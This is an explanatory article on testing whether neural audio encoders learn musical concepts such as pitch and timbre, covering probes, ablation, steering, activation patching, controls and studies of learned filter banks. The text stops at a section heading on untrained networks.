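# Mechanistic interpretability of neural audio encoders: do learned features match musical and acoustic concepts?

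## Sound, convolutional encoders and how their activations are tested

A neural audio encoder is the part of a neural network that turns a sound into a compact array of numbers, called the latent. Music classifiers, audio compressors and music generators all use such arrays. Nobody decides in advance what each number should represent. Training adjusts the encoder's weights until the whole system performs its task, such as compressing a song and playing it back with little audible loss, and finding out what the numbers represent then takes experiments. One number may rise with pitch, another may jump when a string is plucked, and many may not match any concept musicians have a name for.

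Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a network understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach another practical goal such as controlling it. They describe two approaches. Reverse engineering breaks the network into parts and works out what each part does. Concept-based work starts from a concept people already have and looks for the parts that correspond to it. Testing whether an encoder has learned pitch or brightness is concept-based work, so it can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

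McCallum and Grierson (2026) point out in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* that most of this research has dealt with language models and, to a lesser extent, vision models. The methods carry over to audio with few changes, but the best evidence on how they mislead still comes largely from text.

### Sound and its measurements

A digital recorder measures air pressure at regular intervals, commonly 24,000 or 44,100 times a second, and stores the measurements as a list called the waveform. The Fourier transform rewrites a stretch of waveform as a sum of sine waves, and the energy at each frequency is the spectrum. A spectrogram places the spectra of many short, overlapping windows side by side, with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. Longer windows separate close frequencies better but blur timing more. A mel spectrogram pools the frequencies into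 bands that are wider at higher frequencies, roughly as human hearing does.

When a violinist plays the A below middle C, the waveform repeats about 220 times a second, which is its fundamental frequency. Its spectrum has energy at 220 Hz and at whole-number multiples of it (440, 660, 880 Hz and so on), which are the harmonics. The relative strength of the harmonics differs between a violin and a flute playing the same note.

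Siedenburg and McAdams (2017), in *Four Distinctions for the Auditory "Wastebasket" of Timbre*, stress that pitch and timbre, like loudness, are attributes of perception, not of the physical tone. The standard definition of timbre, from the American National Standards Institute, is negative: it is whatever lets a listener tell apart two sounds of equal loudness and pitch. Experimenters who need labels for thousands of recordings cannot ask a listener about each one, so they use computed quantities instead. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) used fundamental frequency, as estimated by the CREPE network, for pitch, root-mean-square energy for loudness, and the spectral centroid for timbre.

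The centroid is the average frequency of a sound weighted by energy, Σ f·E(f) / Σ E(f). A note with three harmonics at 220, 440 and 660 Hz has a centroid of 346 Hz if their energies are 4, 2 and 1, and 534 Hz if their energies are 1, 2 and 4. The fundamental is 220 Hz in both cases, but the second note sounds brighter. Brightness is only one part of timbre. *Music in Our Ears* notes that the way a sound's amplitude rises and dies away also strongly affects perception. A single average centroid doesn't include that information.

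Pitch and brightness tend to vary together, so an activation that correlates with pitch across a set of real recordings may be following brightness. Siedenburg and McAdams observe that an instrument's low registers contain many harmonics and its high registers few, so spectral content varies with fundamental frequency in ordinary recordings. Listeners also confuse the two. Saitis and Wallmark (2024), in *Timbral brightness perception investigated through multimodal interference*, played people two tones of identical pitch and made them choose whether the second was higher or lower. When the second tone was brighter, 83% of responses were "higher", and when it was darker, 87% were "lower". The literature is divided on how deep this confusion goes. *What is a melody?* also describes experiments in which small shifts in one dimension did not affect detection of shifts in the other.

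### One note through a convolutional encoder

A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a kernel or filter, along its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the input values they cover and adds up the products. Each filter produces one output channel, and a filter in a later layer spans all the channels of the previous layer. The stride is how far the filter moves each time, so a stride of 2 gives an output with half as many time steps as the input.

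EnCodec, a neural codec from Meta, is a useful example because much later work examines it. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes an encoder that starts with a convolution with 32 channels and a kernel of 7, followed by four blocks. Each block has two convolutions with kernels of 3, plus a connection that adds the block's input back in, and ends with a strided convolution whose kernel is twice its stride. The strides are 2, 4, 5 and 8, and the number of channels doubles each time. The encoder ends with an LSTM (a recurrent network that carries information forward from one time step to the next) and a final convolution. The example below follows one second of a 220 Hz note, sampled at 24 kHz, through the encoder.

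| Stage | Kernel and stride | Channels × time steps | Steps per 220 Hz cycle | Receptive field (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | – | 1 × 24,000 | 109 | 1 |
| First convolution | 7, 1 | 32 × 24,000 | 109 | 7 |
| Block 1 | 4, 2 | 64 × 12,000 | 54.5 | 14 |
| Block 2 | 8, 4 | 128 × 3,000 | 13.6 | 36 |
| Block 3 | 10, 5 | 256 × 600 | 2.7 | 140 |
| Block 4 | 16, 8 | 512 × 75 | 0.34 | 900 |
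| LSTM | – | 512 × 75 | 0.34 | all earlier audio |
| Last convolution | 7, 1 | 128 × 75 | 0.34 | all earlier audio |

The receptive field is the stretch of input that can influence one value in a layer. Each convolution with kernel size k widens it by (k − 1) times the product of all earlier strides, so the strided convolution in block 3 adds 9 × 8 = 72 samples.

The table shows that much of what a researcher might later find in this encoder is already set before any training. A first-layer filter covers 7 samples, about a sixteenth of one cycle of the note, which is too short to respond appreciably differently to 220 Hz and to 233 Hz, a semitone higher. A whole cycle (109 samples) first fits inside the receptive field at the end of block 3. By the end of block 4, a single time step covers 320 samples, nearly three cycles. A sequence of 75 values a second can represent oscillations only up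 to 37.5 Hz, and any faster oscillation that leaks through appears at a false lower frequency (aliasing). The latent therefore has to represent pitch in some form other than a 220 Hz wave, such as which of the 128 channels are high and by how much. A pattern is an artefact of architecture if filter size, stride or layer arrangement would produce it whatever the network had learned.

*SoundStream* (2021), a codec that EnCodec builds on, uses the same four strides in its example configuration and so also emits one vector per 320 samples. Each block contains three residual units with dilated convolutions, whose filter weights sit 1, 3 or 9 steps apart. Dilation widens the receptive field without lowering the sampling rate further.

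A spectrogram encoder receives input that is already separated by frequency, whereas a waveform encoder has to learn that separation. In *EnCodecMAE*, Pepino, Riera and Ferrer (2023) computed mel spectrograms with windows of 640 samples, a hop of 320 and 128 bands. One second of sound then becomes a 128 × 75 array, the same shape as EnCodec's latent. Unlike the rows of that latent, each row of the spectrogram has a known frequency before any training, so finding frequency selectivity in the first layers of a spectrogram encoder is not very surprising.

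Pepino and colleagues trained two versions of a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns by filling in missing stretches of audio, one with EnCodec input and the other with 128 mel bands. On a task with 88 possible pitches, the EnCodec version reached 91.7% accuracy and the mel version 84.6%. The mel version did better overall across a mix of speech, music and environmental tasks. Limited frequency resolution probably contributes to its lower pitch accuracy, since a 640-sample window spaces frequency bins 37.5 Hz apart, while 220 Hz and the next semitone are 13 Hz apart. The upper harmonics of the two notes are further apart, which partly compensates.

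### Recording and overwriting a layer

Every test starts by getting at the numbers inside the network while it runs. The usual tool is an activation hook, a small function attached to a layer. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a documentation page for the PyTorch software library, gives the rule: the library calls the hook each time the layer has computed its output, and if the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output. One mechanism therefore serves for both watching and meddling. In pseudocode:

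```
saved = {}

function record(layer, input, output):
    saved["block3"] = copy(output)      # returns nothing, so nothing changes

function overwrite(layer, input, output):
    new = copy(output)
    new[channel 17, all time steps] = 0
    return new                          # later layers receive this instead

attach record to encoder.block3;     run encoder on the note;  detach
attach overwrite to encoder.block3;  run encoder on the note;  detach
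```

McCallum and Grierson, who worked on the decoder of a music synthesiser called RAVE, recorded activations after each convolution's nonlinearity but before the residual connection added the earlier signal back in. Recording them after that addition would have mixed the layer's own contribution with the signal from earlier layers.

### The tests

**Correlation of single units** is the simplest method. The researcher runs a few hundred sounds of known pitch through the network, reduces each channel's output to one number per sound (its average over time, for example), and correlates those numbers with pitch. McCallum and Grierson used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares rank orders and so detects any steady rise or fall. To set a threshold, they shuffled the pitch labels 500 times and took the 95th percentile of the resulting correlations. With 500 sounds, that threshold is near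 0.09, and about 5% of units will exceed it by chance. A unit can also be very informative about pitch and still score close to zero, for example if it responds strongly around 220 Hz and weakly above and below.

**Probes** use many units at once. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a setup in which a separate small model g learns to predict a property from the activations of a fixed network f at some layer. Researchers record that layer's activations for every sound, split the sounds into training and test sets, fit g on the training set and score it on the test set. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class. A nonlinear probe adds at least one hidden layer and can pick up relations that no weighted sum captures. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the property is present in the activations but encoded nonlinearly.

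A more powerful probe also has more room to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on a language model by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising. A linear and a nonlinear probe were almost equally accurate on real part-of-speech labels, at 97.2% and 97.3%. But the nonlinear probe memorised far more of the random labels, scoring 92.8% against the linear probe's 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one.

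**Ablation** removes a channel or direction from a network's activations and checks what the network does worse without it. The crude version sets a channel to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that replacing the channel with its average over the dataset is slightly better, because zero has no special meaning for most activations and may be a value that later layers never normally receive. Ablating a direction means subtracting the component of the activation h along a unit vector v, so that h becomes h − (h·v)v at every time step.

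**Steering** adds a direction v to the activations h instead of removing one, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the researcher checks, for example, whether the fundamental of the decoded sound has risen while the centroid has stayed the same. One option for v is a probe's weights. Paek and colleagues added scaled probe weights to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the latent as a sum of a few learned directions. Another option is the mean difference, which is the average activation for high notes minus the average for low ones. These two options can point in different directions. Suppose channel 1 carries pitch plus loudness and channel 2 carries loudness alone. The best linear probe for pitch subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, so its weights are (1, −1), but raising the pitch moves the activations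 along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's weights would therefore also lower channel 2, which changes the encoded loudness.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) gives the ideal linear probe for two classes as the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. The probe and the mean difference therefore point the same way only when this multiplication leaves the vector's direction unchanged. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a linear probe perfectly separated two kinds of reasoning step in a 70-billion-parameter language model. But steering along the probe's weights suppressed tool use less than steering along the mean difference scaled to the same length, leaving an average of 1.235 tool uses rather than 0.235.

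**Swapping activations**, or activation patching, is the most controlled of the five. For sound it might go like this:

1. Pick two notes that differ in one respect, such as 220 Hz and 330 Hz on the same instrument, with the same length, loudness and starting time.
2. Run the first note and save the output of one layer, or of a few channels in it.
3. Run the second note, overwriting those channels with the saved values.
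4. Measure the pitch of the output, or the classifier's answer, and see how far it has moved from the second note towards the first.
5. Repeat for the other layers and channels.

The timing of the two notes needs to be matched carefully, because each saved value belongs to a particular time step. Swapping values changes only what differs between the notes, which is an advantage over ablation, where zeroing a channel disturbs everything it carries, whether or not it relates to pitch. Facchiano and colleagues have used swapping to change binary attributes in a music generator, according to *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026).

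Swapping activations tests either sufficiency or necessity, depending on the direction of the swap. Suppose a network handles the 220 Hz note correctly and the other note serves as the corrupted input. If copying values from the correct run into the corrupted one restores the right behaviour, those values are sufficient to restore it. If copying corrupted values into the correct run breaks the behaviour, the original values were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. When the output needs both A and B, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either breaks the output. When either A or B is enough, restoring one restores the output, but corrupting only one does nothing. Language models can have this second kind of redundancy, with backup components compensating for about 70% of the effect of an ablated one. A small effect from ablating a unit is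 therefore weak evidence that the unit was not contributing.

These last three tests measure little on an encoder alone, because changing a layer always changes the latent somehow. To tell what the change did, researchers need a decoder or classifier that takes the latent as input.

### Decodable, localised, used

A property is *decodable* from a layer when a probe can predict it from the layer's activations on sounds the probe was not trained on. It is *localised* when a probe can predict it from only a few units or directions, and a new probe trained without them fails. It is *used* when changing the units or directions that carry it changes the output as predicted.

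A probe can decode a concept that no single channel represents strongly, because small contributions add up. If 256 channels each correlate with pitch at only 0.1, and their noise is independent, the best weighted sum of them correlates with pitch at 0.85, so a probe would do well even though inspecting single channels would reveal little. A channel that does follow pitch may also follow other things. Sharkey and colleagues recount that early work on single neurons found units that respond to several unrelated features, which the field calls polysemantic. A linear probe always returns a direction, but this locates the target only in a weak sense. The stricter test is to remove that direction, train a new probe on what is left, and see whether it also succeeds.

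A channel can follow pitch closely even if the next layer gives it no weight, so finding such a channel does not show that the network uses it. In a study described by Belinkov, Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a language model by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out what the probes had found. Removing properties that the probes had decoded with high accuracy did not always reduce the model's performance much. In other work that Belinkov reviews, probes recovered a property even from models whose training task did not require it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), on medical question answering, found almost no correlation between a probe's confidence on a question and how much steering helped on that question (r = −0.002).

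The decoder of a codec such as EnCodec can rebuild a melody from the latent, so the latent must contain the pitch in some form. A sufficiently powerful probe with enough data should be able to extract it, so we learn little when it succeeds. It is more informative to test how simple a probe can be and still extract the pitch, and whether training the codec made the pitch easier to extract.

### Controls

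Shuffling the labels tests the evaluation procedure. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes permuting the training labels, leaving the activations and test labels unchanged, and retraining the probe. If the score does not fall to chance, something is wrong with the evaluation. This is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's, in which each word kept the same random label in training and test, so memorisation raised the test score and could be measured. An audio equivalent would give each recording one random label and put clips of the same recording in both the training and test sets.

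An untrained copy of the network has the same layers and strides but random weights. Comparing the trained network with such a copy, or preferably several, separates what the network learned from what any network of that shape passes along. Belinkov notes that a probe can decode significant information even from random features, so this baseline can be high.

A probe trained on the raw spectrogram tests whether the network was needed. *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (2024) compared such probes with probes of music generators. The mel spectrogram alone scored between 0.712 and 0.995 on the seven music-theory tasks, with an average of 0.847, so a network's score of 0.9 on one of them is weak evidence that the network was needed. If the network scores lower than the spectrogram, its layers have made the property harder to read than it was in the input.

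When a direction is steered or ablated, the matching control is a random direction of equal size. Pushing activations far enough in any direction will change the output, so the direction of interest has to have a larger and more specific effect than the random one. The tool-use experiment met this standard, since its random direction left 1.680 tool uses and the mean difference left 0.235. A single random direction is still weak evidence. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered a language model's stories, the one random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at double that strength, while the probe's direction shifted it by about 18 to 34 points. If the steering effect had been weaker, a different random draw could have changed the conclusion. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*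 matches pushes by effect instead of length, adjusting each one until it disturbs the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. This is a fairer comparison where the network is more sensitive along some directions than others.

The last control, which is specific to sound, uses tones in which pitch and brightness vary independently. *Pitch contour impairment in congenital amusia*, a listening study, used tones with one of four fixed fundamentals, including 220 Hz, and redistributed energy among ten harmonics to make five levels of brightness. Saitis and Wallmark used a similar synthesis with the centroid at either two or six times the fundamental. That suits listeners, but it can confound a test of a network, because a centroid defined as a multiple of the fundamental still rises in hertz whenever the pitch does. A safer set pairs every fundamental with every centroid, for instance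 fundamentals of 220 and 440 Hz, each with centroids of 880 and 1,760 Hz. A unit that follows pitch should then respond differently to the two fundamentals but not to the two centroids. Pure sine tones, a popular test signal, cannot separate pitch from brightness because a sine tone's only frequency is both its fundamental and its centroid.

### An invented pitch probe

The accuracies in this example are made up. A linear probe on one layer of a trained encoder predicts the correct note 80% of the time, choosing from 66 pitch classes, the number Paek and colleagues used. The same probe scores 70% on an untrained copy of the encoder and about 1.5%, or one in 66, on shuffled labels.

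The difference between 0.80 and 0.015 supports the claim that pitch, or something correlated with pitch in this set of sounds, can be decoded from the layer. The score is not an artifact of the evaluation. The size of the gap does not measure learning, however, because the untrained copy scores above chance by nearly as much.

Training accounts for only the gap between 0.80 and 0.70. It cut the error rate by a third, from 30% to 20%, which is a real improvement but much less impressive than "80% accuracy" sounds. How reliable this gap is depends on the test set. With 1,000 independent test notes, it is about five standard errors; with 100, it is about one and a half, and another random initialisation might close it. The trained encoder may hold more information about pitch, or it may only have arranged the same information so that a weighted sum can recover it. A nonlinear probe on both networks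 would help to tell which.

The missing baseline, a probe on the raw spectrogram, could change the interpretation again. If it scored 0.85, the encoder would have made pitch slightly harder to read, and training would only have reduced the loss. If it scored 0.40, even the random layers would have made pitch easier to read. Brightness remains a possible explanation until someone runs the probe on crossed tones. None of the three scores shows whether a few channels carry the pitch, or whether changing those channels would make the decoder play a different note.

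## The filters that waveform networks learn

Speech researchers were the first to check whether waveform networks learn to separate frequencies. Yadav (2022) reviews this early work in *Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification*. Palaz and colleagues examined the first layers of speech recognisers in 2013 and 2015. Golik and colleagues reported in 2015 that most first-layer filters in their recogniser had become narrow band-pass filters, which let one range of frequencies through and suppress the rest. A bank of such filters does roughly what a spectrogram does, so researchers came to describe these networks as learning their own frequency analysis.

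### From weights to a frequency response

If a sine wave enters a convolutional filter with a stride of 1, a sine wave of the same frequency comes out, louder or quieter and shifted in time. The filter's frequency response is the amplification at each frequency f. It is the Fourier transform of the filter's weights h[0], h[1], h[2] and so on, where s is the sampling rate:

|H(f)| = |Σ h[n] · e^(−2πi·f·n/s)|

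A filter with three weights can do little more than favor low, high or middle frequencies. For audio sampled at 22,050 Hz, the weights (1, 1, 1) amplify a constant signal threefold and cancel a tone at 7,350 Hz, so they mostly pass low frequencies. The weights (1, −2, 1) cancel a constant signal and amplify the highest possible frequency, 11,025 Hz, fourfold. The weights (1, 0, −1) cancel both extremes and respond most at about 5,500 Hz. Longer filters can separate closer frequencies. As a rule of thumb, the smallest separation is about the sampling rate divided by the filter's length in samples, which is 3,400 Hz for the 7-sample filters at the start of the 24 kHz EnCodec model.

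Qu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network from Raw Waveforms*, applied the transform to a network trained on city sounds such as sirens and drilling. Most of the filters were centred below 2.5 kHz, and the spacing between centres grew almost exponentially. A few had no clear centre.

The formula only describes the first layer, because deeper filters act on signals that have already passed through nonlinearities. For those, Lee, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms*, used gradient ascent, which leaves the trained weights alone and adjusts the input:

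1. Generate 729 samples of random noise.
2. Run them through the network and read off the activation of the chosen filter.
3. Compute by backpropagation how much that activation would rise if each input sample rose slightly.
4. Normalise these gradients and add them to the input.
5. Repeat several times, then take the spectrum of the resulting waveform.

The result is one input that excites the filter strongly. Other inputs may excite it just as much, so a filter that responds to two unrelated sounds can look as if it responds to one.

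### Many copies of the same filter

Li, Qian and Wang (2015), in *Automatic Instrument Recognition in Polyphonic Music Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to identify which of 11 categories of instrument were playing in one-second clips from 122 songs. Its first layer had 256 filters, each 3,101 samples long. The network labelled all the instruments correctly in 25.8% of clips, compared with 18.2% for the better of two classifiers using hand-designed features. When Li and colleagues sorted the filters by dominant frequency, the spectra looked like an auditory filter bank. However, many of the filters were time-shifted copies of one another. A music-tagging network that Dieleman and Schrauwen built in 2014 also contained such copies.

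The network learns shifted copies of a filter because of phase, the position of a wave within its cycle. A filter shaped like a 220 Hz wave gives a large positive output when it lines up with a 220 Hz tone. A quarter of a cycle later the output is zero, and after half a cycle it is large and negative, though a listener hears a steady tone throughout. To get a steady response, the network can take the maximum over a whole cycle (max-pooling) or keep several shifted copies of the filter so that one is always nearly aligned.

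The pooling windows in the instrument network were too short for the first option. They covered 40 samples, which at a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz contain a full cycle only for frequencies above about 1,100 Hz. Below that, the pooled output still depends on where in the cycle the window falls. Li and colleagues found the copies unsurprising, since their architecture made it hard to learn to ignore phase. A researcher who counted these filters as separate features would overestimate how much the network had learned about music. Two copies a quarter of a cycle apart would be enough to remove the dependence on phase if the network could square their outputs and add them, because sin² + cos² is always 1. A magnitude spectrogram discards phase in a similar way.

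If phase is the obstacle, shorter filters should help, since they have fewer alignments to cover. Lee and colleagues tested a range of filter lengths on a task with 50 music tags. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a random track with a tag ranks above a random track without it. The waveform network with 729-sample filters scored 0.8655, and the one with 3-sample filters scored 0.9055, nearly matching the best mel-spectrogram network's 0.9059. But the networks with shorter filters also had more layers, which could explain the gain.

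Two of the comparisons hold the depth and the stride fixed. At a stride of 243, shortening the filters from 729 to 243 samples raised the AUC by 0.008. At a stride of 81, shortening them from 243 to 81 samples raised it by 0.003. The same changes to the spectrogram's window, where phase plays no part, raised the AUC by 0.004 at a stride of 243 and lowered it by 0.003 at a stride of 81. The waveform networks benefited more both times, as the phase explanation predicts, but the differences are small and have no error bars.

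### A roughly logarithmic scale

Lee and colleagues used gradient ascent to examine their sample-level network, which has very short filters. The first layer showed three frequency bands, an artefact of the architecture that they attribute to the filter length of 3. In deeper layers the preferred frequencies spread out, with many filters at low frequencies and progressively fewer at high ones, much as on the mel scale. This pattern grew stronger with depth.

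Lee and colleagues plotted the filters in order of peak frequency, which produces a rising curve even for random filters. Only the bend in the curve is informative, because it shows that the filters are concentrated at low frequencies. Lee and colleagues did not plot an untrained network for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the bend comes from training.

A second paper gives some evidence that the filters depend on the training data. In *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2017) trained nearly identical networks on music, on spoken commands, and on traffic and warning sounds, all resampled to 16 kHz. More filters responded to low frequencies in the music network than in the speech network. The filters trained on traffic and warning sounds concentrated even more on low frequencies and had simpler spectra. Lee and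 colleagues suggest this is probably because the sounds were simple. They judged these differences by eye from one plot per dataset.

Work on animal calls supports the same conclusion. Adult marmosets call at fundamentals of roughly 6 to 13 kHz. In *On feature representations for marmoset vocal communication analysis*, Sarkar, Wierucka and colleagues (2025) trained networks on marmoset recordings and added up the normalised frequency responses of all 128 first-layer filters. The sum emphasised frequencies from 4 or 5 kHz upwards when the audio was limited to 8 kHz, and also the region around 10 kHz and above when a wider range was available.

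Whether a network learns a logarithmic frequency scale depends partly on its architecture. In *Multi-Span Acoustic Modelling using Raw Waveform Signals*, von Platen, Zhang and Woodland (2019) found the usual auditory spacing in a speech recogniser with a single set of first-layer filters. When they gave the network three parallel sets of 50-sample filters, with strides of 4, 9 and 15, the filters covered the whole spectrum without following the mel curve. This network had a word error rate of 17.1%, compared with 18.1% for one using mel features.

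### Filters that have to be band-pass

Filters learned without constraints are often untidy, with noisy responses or several unrelated peaks. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, removed this freedom. Each first-layer filter in SincNet is the difference between two low-pass filters:

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

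Training adjusts only the lower cutoff f₁ and the upper cutoff f₂ of each filter, so 80 filters of 251 samples need 160 learned numbers instead of 20,080. The formula guarantees a band-pass shape, so finding that shape in SincNet is not evidence that the network learned it. The network can learn only where to put the bands.

In a SincNet trained to identify speakers, the filters' summed response peaked around the pitch range of the human voice, near 500 Hz, and between 900 and 1,400 Hz. Ravanelli and Bengio match the upper two peaks to formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. An ordinary convolutional network showed no clear formant peaks. It misidentified 1.00% of speakers on the larger of two datasets, against 0.96% for SincNet, and 1.65% on the smaller, against 0.85%. Filters that match formants make a network easier to interpret and seem to help when data are scarce, but a network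 can identify speakers very well without them.

Ravanelli and Bengio also directly tested whether data shape the filters. They added strong noise between 2.0 and 2.5 kHz to speech recordings and trained both kinds of network to recognise the speech. Both developed a gap in their summed filter response in that band, SincNet after only one hour of speech.

### Learnable filters that hardly move

*LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021), a learnable front end from Google, takes a similar approach. A front end is the part of a network that turns the waveform into a spectrogram-like array for a classifier. LEAF uses 40 Gabor filters, which are sine waves inside a bell-shaped envelope, and training adjusts each one's centre frequency and bandwidth. The filters are complex-valued, so each works as a pair of waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and squaring the magnitude removes most of the dependence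 on phase. LEAF then smooths each channel and applies a learned compression that evens out loudness.

LEAF averaged 76.9% over eight tasks, against 73.9% for a fixed mel filter bank with logarithmic compression. Most of the gain came from LEAF's compression, which added 2.1 points even with fixed mel filters. The learned filters added less than one point. They stayed close to the mel scale on which they had started, though they covered a somewhat wider range, and Zeghidour and colleagues took this as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point. The Gabor form probably contributes to this stability, since filters that started from the same bank but had all 401 weights free to change became spiky and scattered across the spectrum.

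Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022), in *EfficientLEAF*, could not reproduce a consistent advantage over fixed mel filters on six tasks. The filters also changed little in training, and raising the front end's learning rate to make them change more worsened classification. Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2024), in *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, compared the components before and after training on three speech tasks and found that only the compression had changed. Freezing the entire front end at its initial values barely affected keyword recognition, which fell from 95.2% to 94.8%. They suggest that the initial filters may already be optimal.

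Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) had already tested that explanation in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn* by starting LEAF from four different filter banks. Two followed scales of human hearing (mel and Bark), one had evenly spaced filters, and one was random. They measured how far the filters moved with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which treats each filter's frequency response as a probability distribution and runs from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (no overlap).

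| Starting filters | Movement, speech detection | F1 score, speech detection | Movement, bird species | Accuracy, bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

The other three banks did not move towards the mel scale, as they would have if it were the optimum and training could find it. The evenly spaced bank moved least on speech detection and performed best on both tasks. The random bank moved most, but it still performed worse than the others on speech detection. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the optimisation gets stuck near its starting point. This seems more convincing than the idea that the mel filters were already optimal, at least for these two tasks.

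*Basic Filters for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Music* (2017) offers a likely reason, that the classifier behind the filters can adapt instead. SincNet's response to the noisy band suggests that constrained filters do move when the data favor it strongly enough. A learned filter bank that looks like the mel scale is therefore weak evidence about the data if it started on the mel scale.

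Filters that start from random weights give better evidence, because any order in them has to come from training. Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, trained such filters in a speech recogniser they designed to avoid copying classical methods. Its behaviour was still consistent with long-established observations about learned filters. Its word error rate on noisier test speech was 5.9%, the same as when the filters started as a Gammatone bank, a standard model of the ear.

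Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Instabilities in Convnets for Raw Audio* that the output energy of a random filter bank varies more between random draws when the input is periodic, as sustained musical notes nearly are. In their simulations, the energy varied much more for a sustained flute note than for a snare drum hit. This instability is worst with few, long filters, and their preliminary experiments indicated that training does not correct it.

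Designers of the newest front ends mostly assume that the filters will stay close to where they start. Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, repeat the finding that LEAF's filters do so. Their front end keeps the centre frequencies fixed and uses a small controller network to adjust how narrow each filter is, frame by frame, while the system runs.

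### Listening to the middle layers

Nearly all of this work concerns the first layer or the peak frequency of deeper filters. Yadav's thesis describes a method, called sonification, for hearing what intermediate layers respond to. It sends one channel's activations backwards through the network, using transposed convolutions to reverse the convolutions and an approximate inverse for the pooling. The output is a waveform containing the parts of the original sound that drove the channel. Waveform networks suit this method well because there is no need to estimate the phase that a spectrogram discards.

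Yadav compared two versions of a 12-layer network trained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled YouTube clips. One version learned from the labels, and the other learned without them by matching different segments of the same recording (contrastive training). The contrastive network produced recognisable sounds in all its layers, while the label-trained network produced its clearest ones in layers 3 to 7.

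Yadav then subtracted the sonifications from the input, and recognition accuracy fell drastically. This comes closer than a plot of filters to showing that the network uses these sounds. The test would be stronger with a control that removes an equally loud but unrelated part of each recording, since removing most of the energy would hurt any classifier. A recognisable dog's bark in a channel's output also does not show that the channel detects barks, because the bark was already in the recording.

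### Frequency, pitch and timbre

A band-pass filter is evidence that a network is sensitive to a range of frequencies. A narrow filter centred on 660 Hz responds to a note at 660 Hz, the second harmonic of a note at 330 Hz and the third harmonic of a note at 220 Hz, which are three different pitches. Its output also rises if the 220 Hz note gets brighter or louder while its pitch stays the same. Later layers have to combine the outputs of several filters and find the spacing of the harmonics to determine pitch, and compare energy across the whole filter bank to determine brightness. Other aspects of timbre, such as a note's attack, depend on how the outputs change over time.

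A comb filter comes closer to detecting pitch. *Combolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a layer of comb filters, each of which feeds its output back after a learned delay. With a delay of 109 samples at 24 kHz, a filter resonates at about 220 Hz and its multiples, so it responds to a whole harmonic series. Its response doesn't uniquely identify a pitch, however, because a filter tuned to 110 Hz also resonates at every harmonic of a 220 Hz note. The harmonic structure is also designed rather than learned, like the band-pass shape in SincNet.

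Different sounds can also activate the same filters. *SincDPNet* (2026) is a network with SincNet-style filters that recognises bathroom activities from their sounds. It responds to several kinds of running water with nearly the same filters, and it tends to confuse those sounds with one another.

One of Schlüter and Gutenbrunner's six tasks was naming the pitch of single instrument notes, with 128 possible answers. LEAF reached 92.2% accuracy, and a fixed mel filter bank with a different compression stage reached 91.9%. Learning the filters made almost no difference, so these networks must distinguish notes mostly in later layers.

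## What untrained networks already provide

In the LEAF experiments, training changed the first-layer filters very little. Some researchers have left every layer of a network at its random starting weights and trained only a small classifier on its activations, so whatever the network contributes comes from the arrangement of its layers.

The idea came from image recognition. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) attributed a surprising fraction of the performance of some leading methods to architecture alone. In audio, random networks served only as occasional baselines until *Randomly weighted CNNs for (music) audio classification* (Pons and Serra, 2018) compared them systematically.

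### Genre, rhythm and street sounds from random weights

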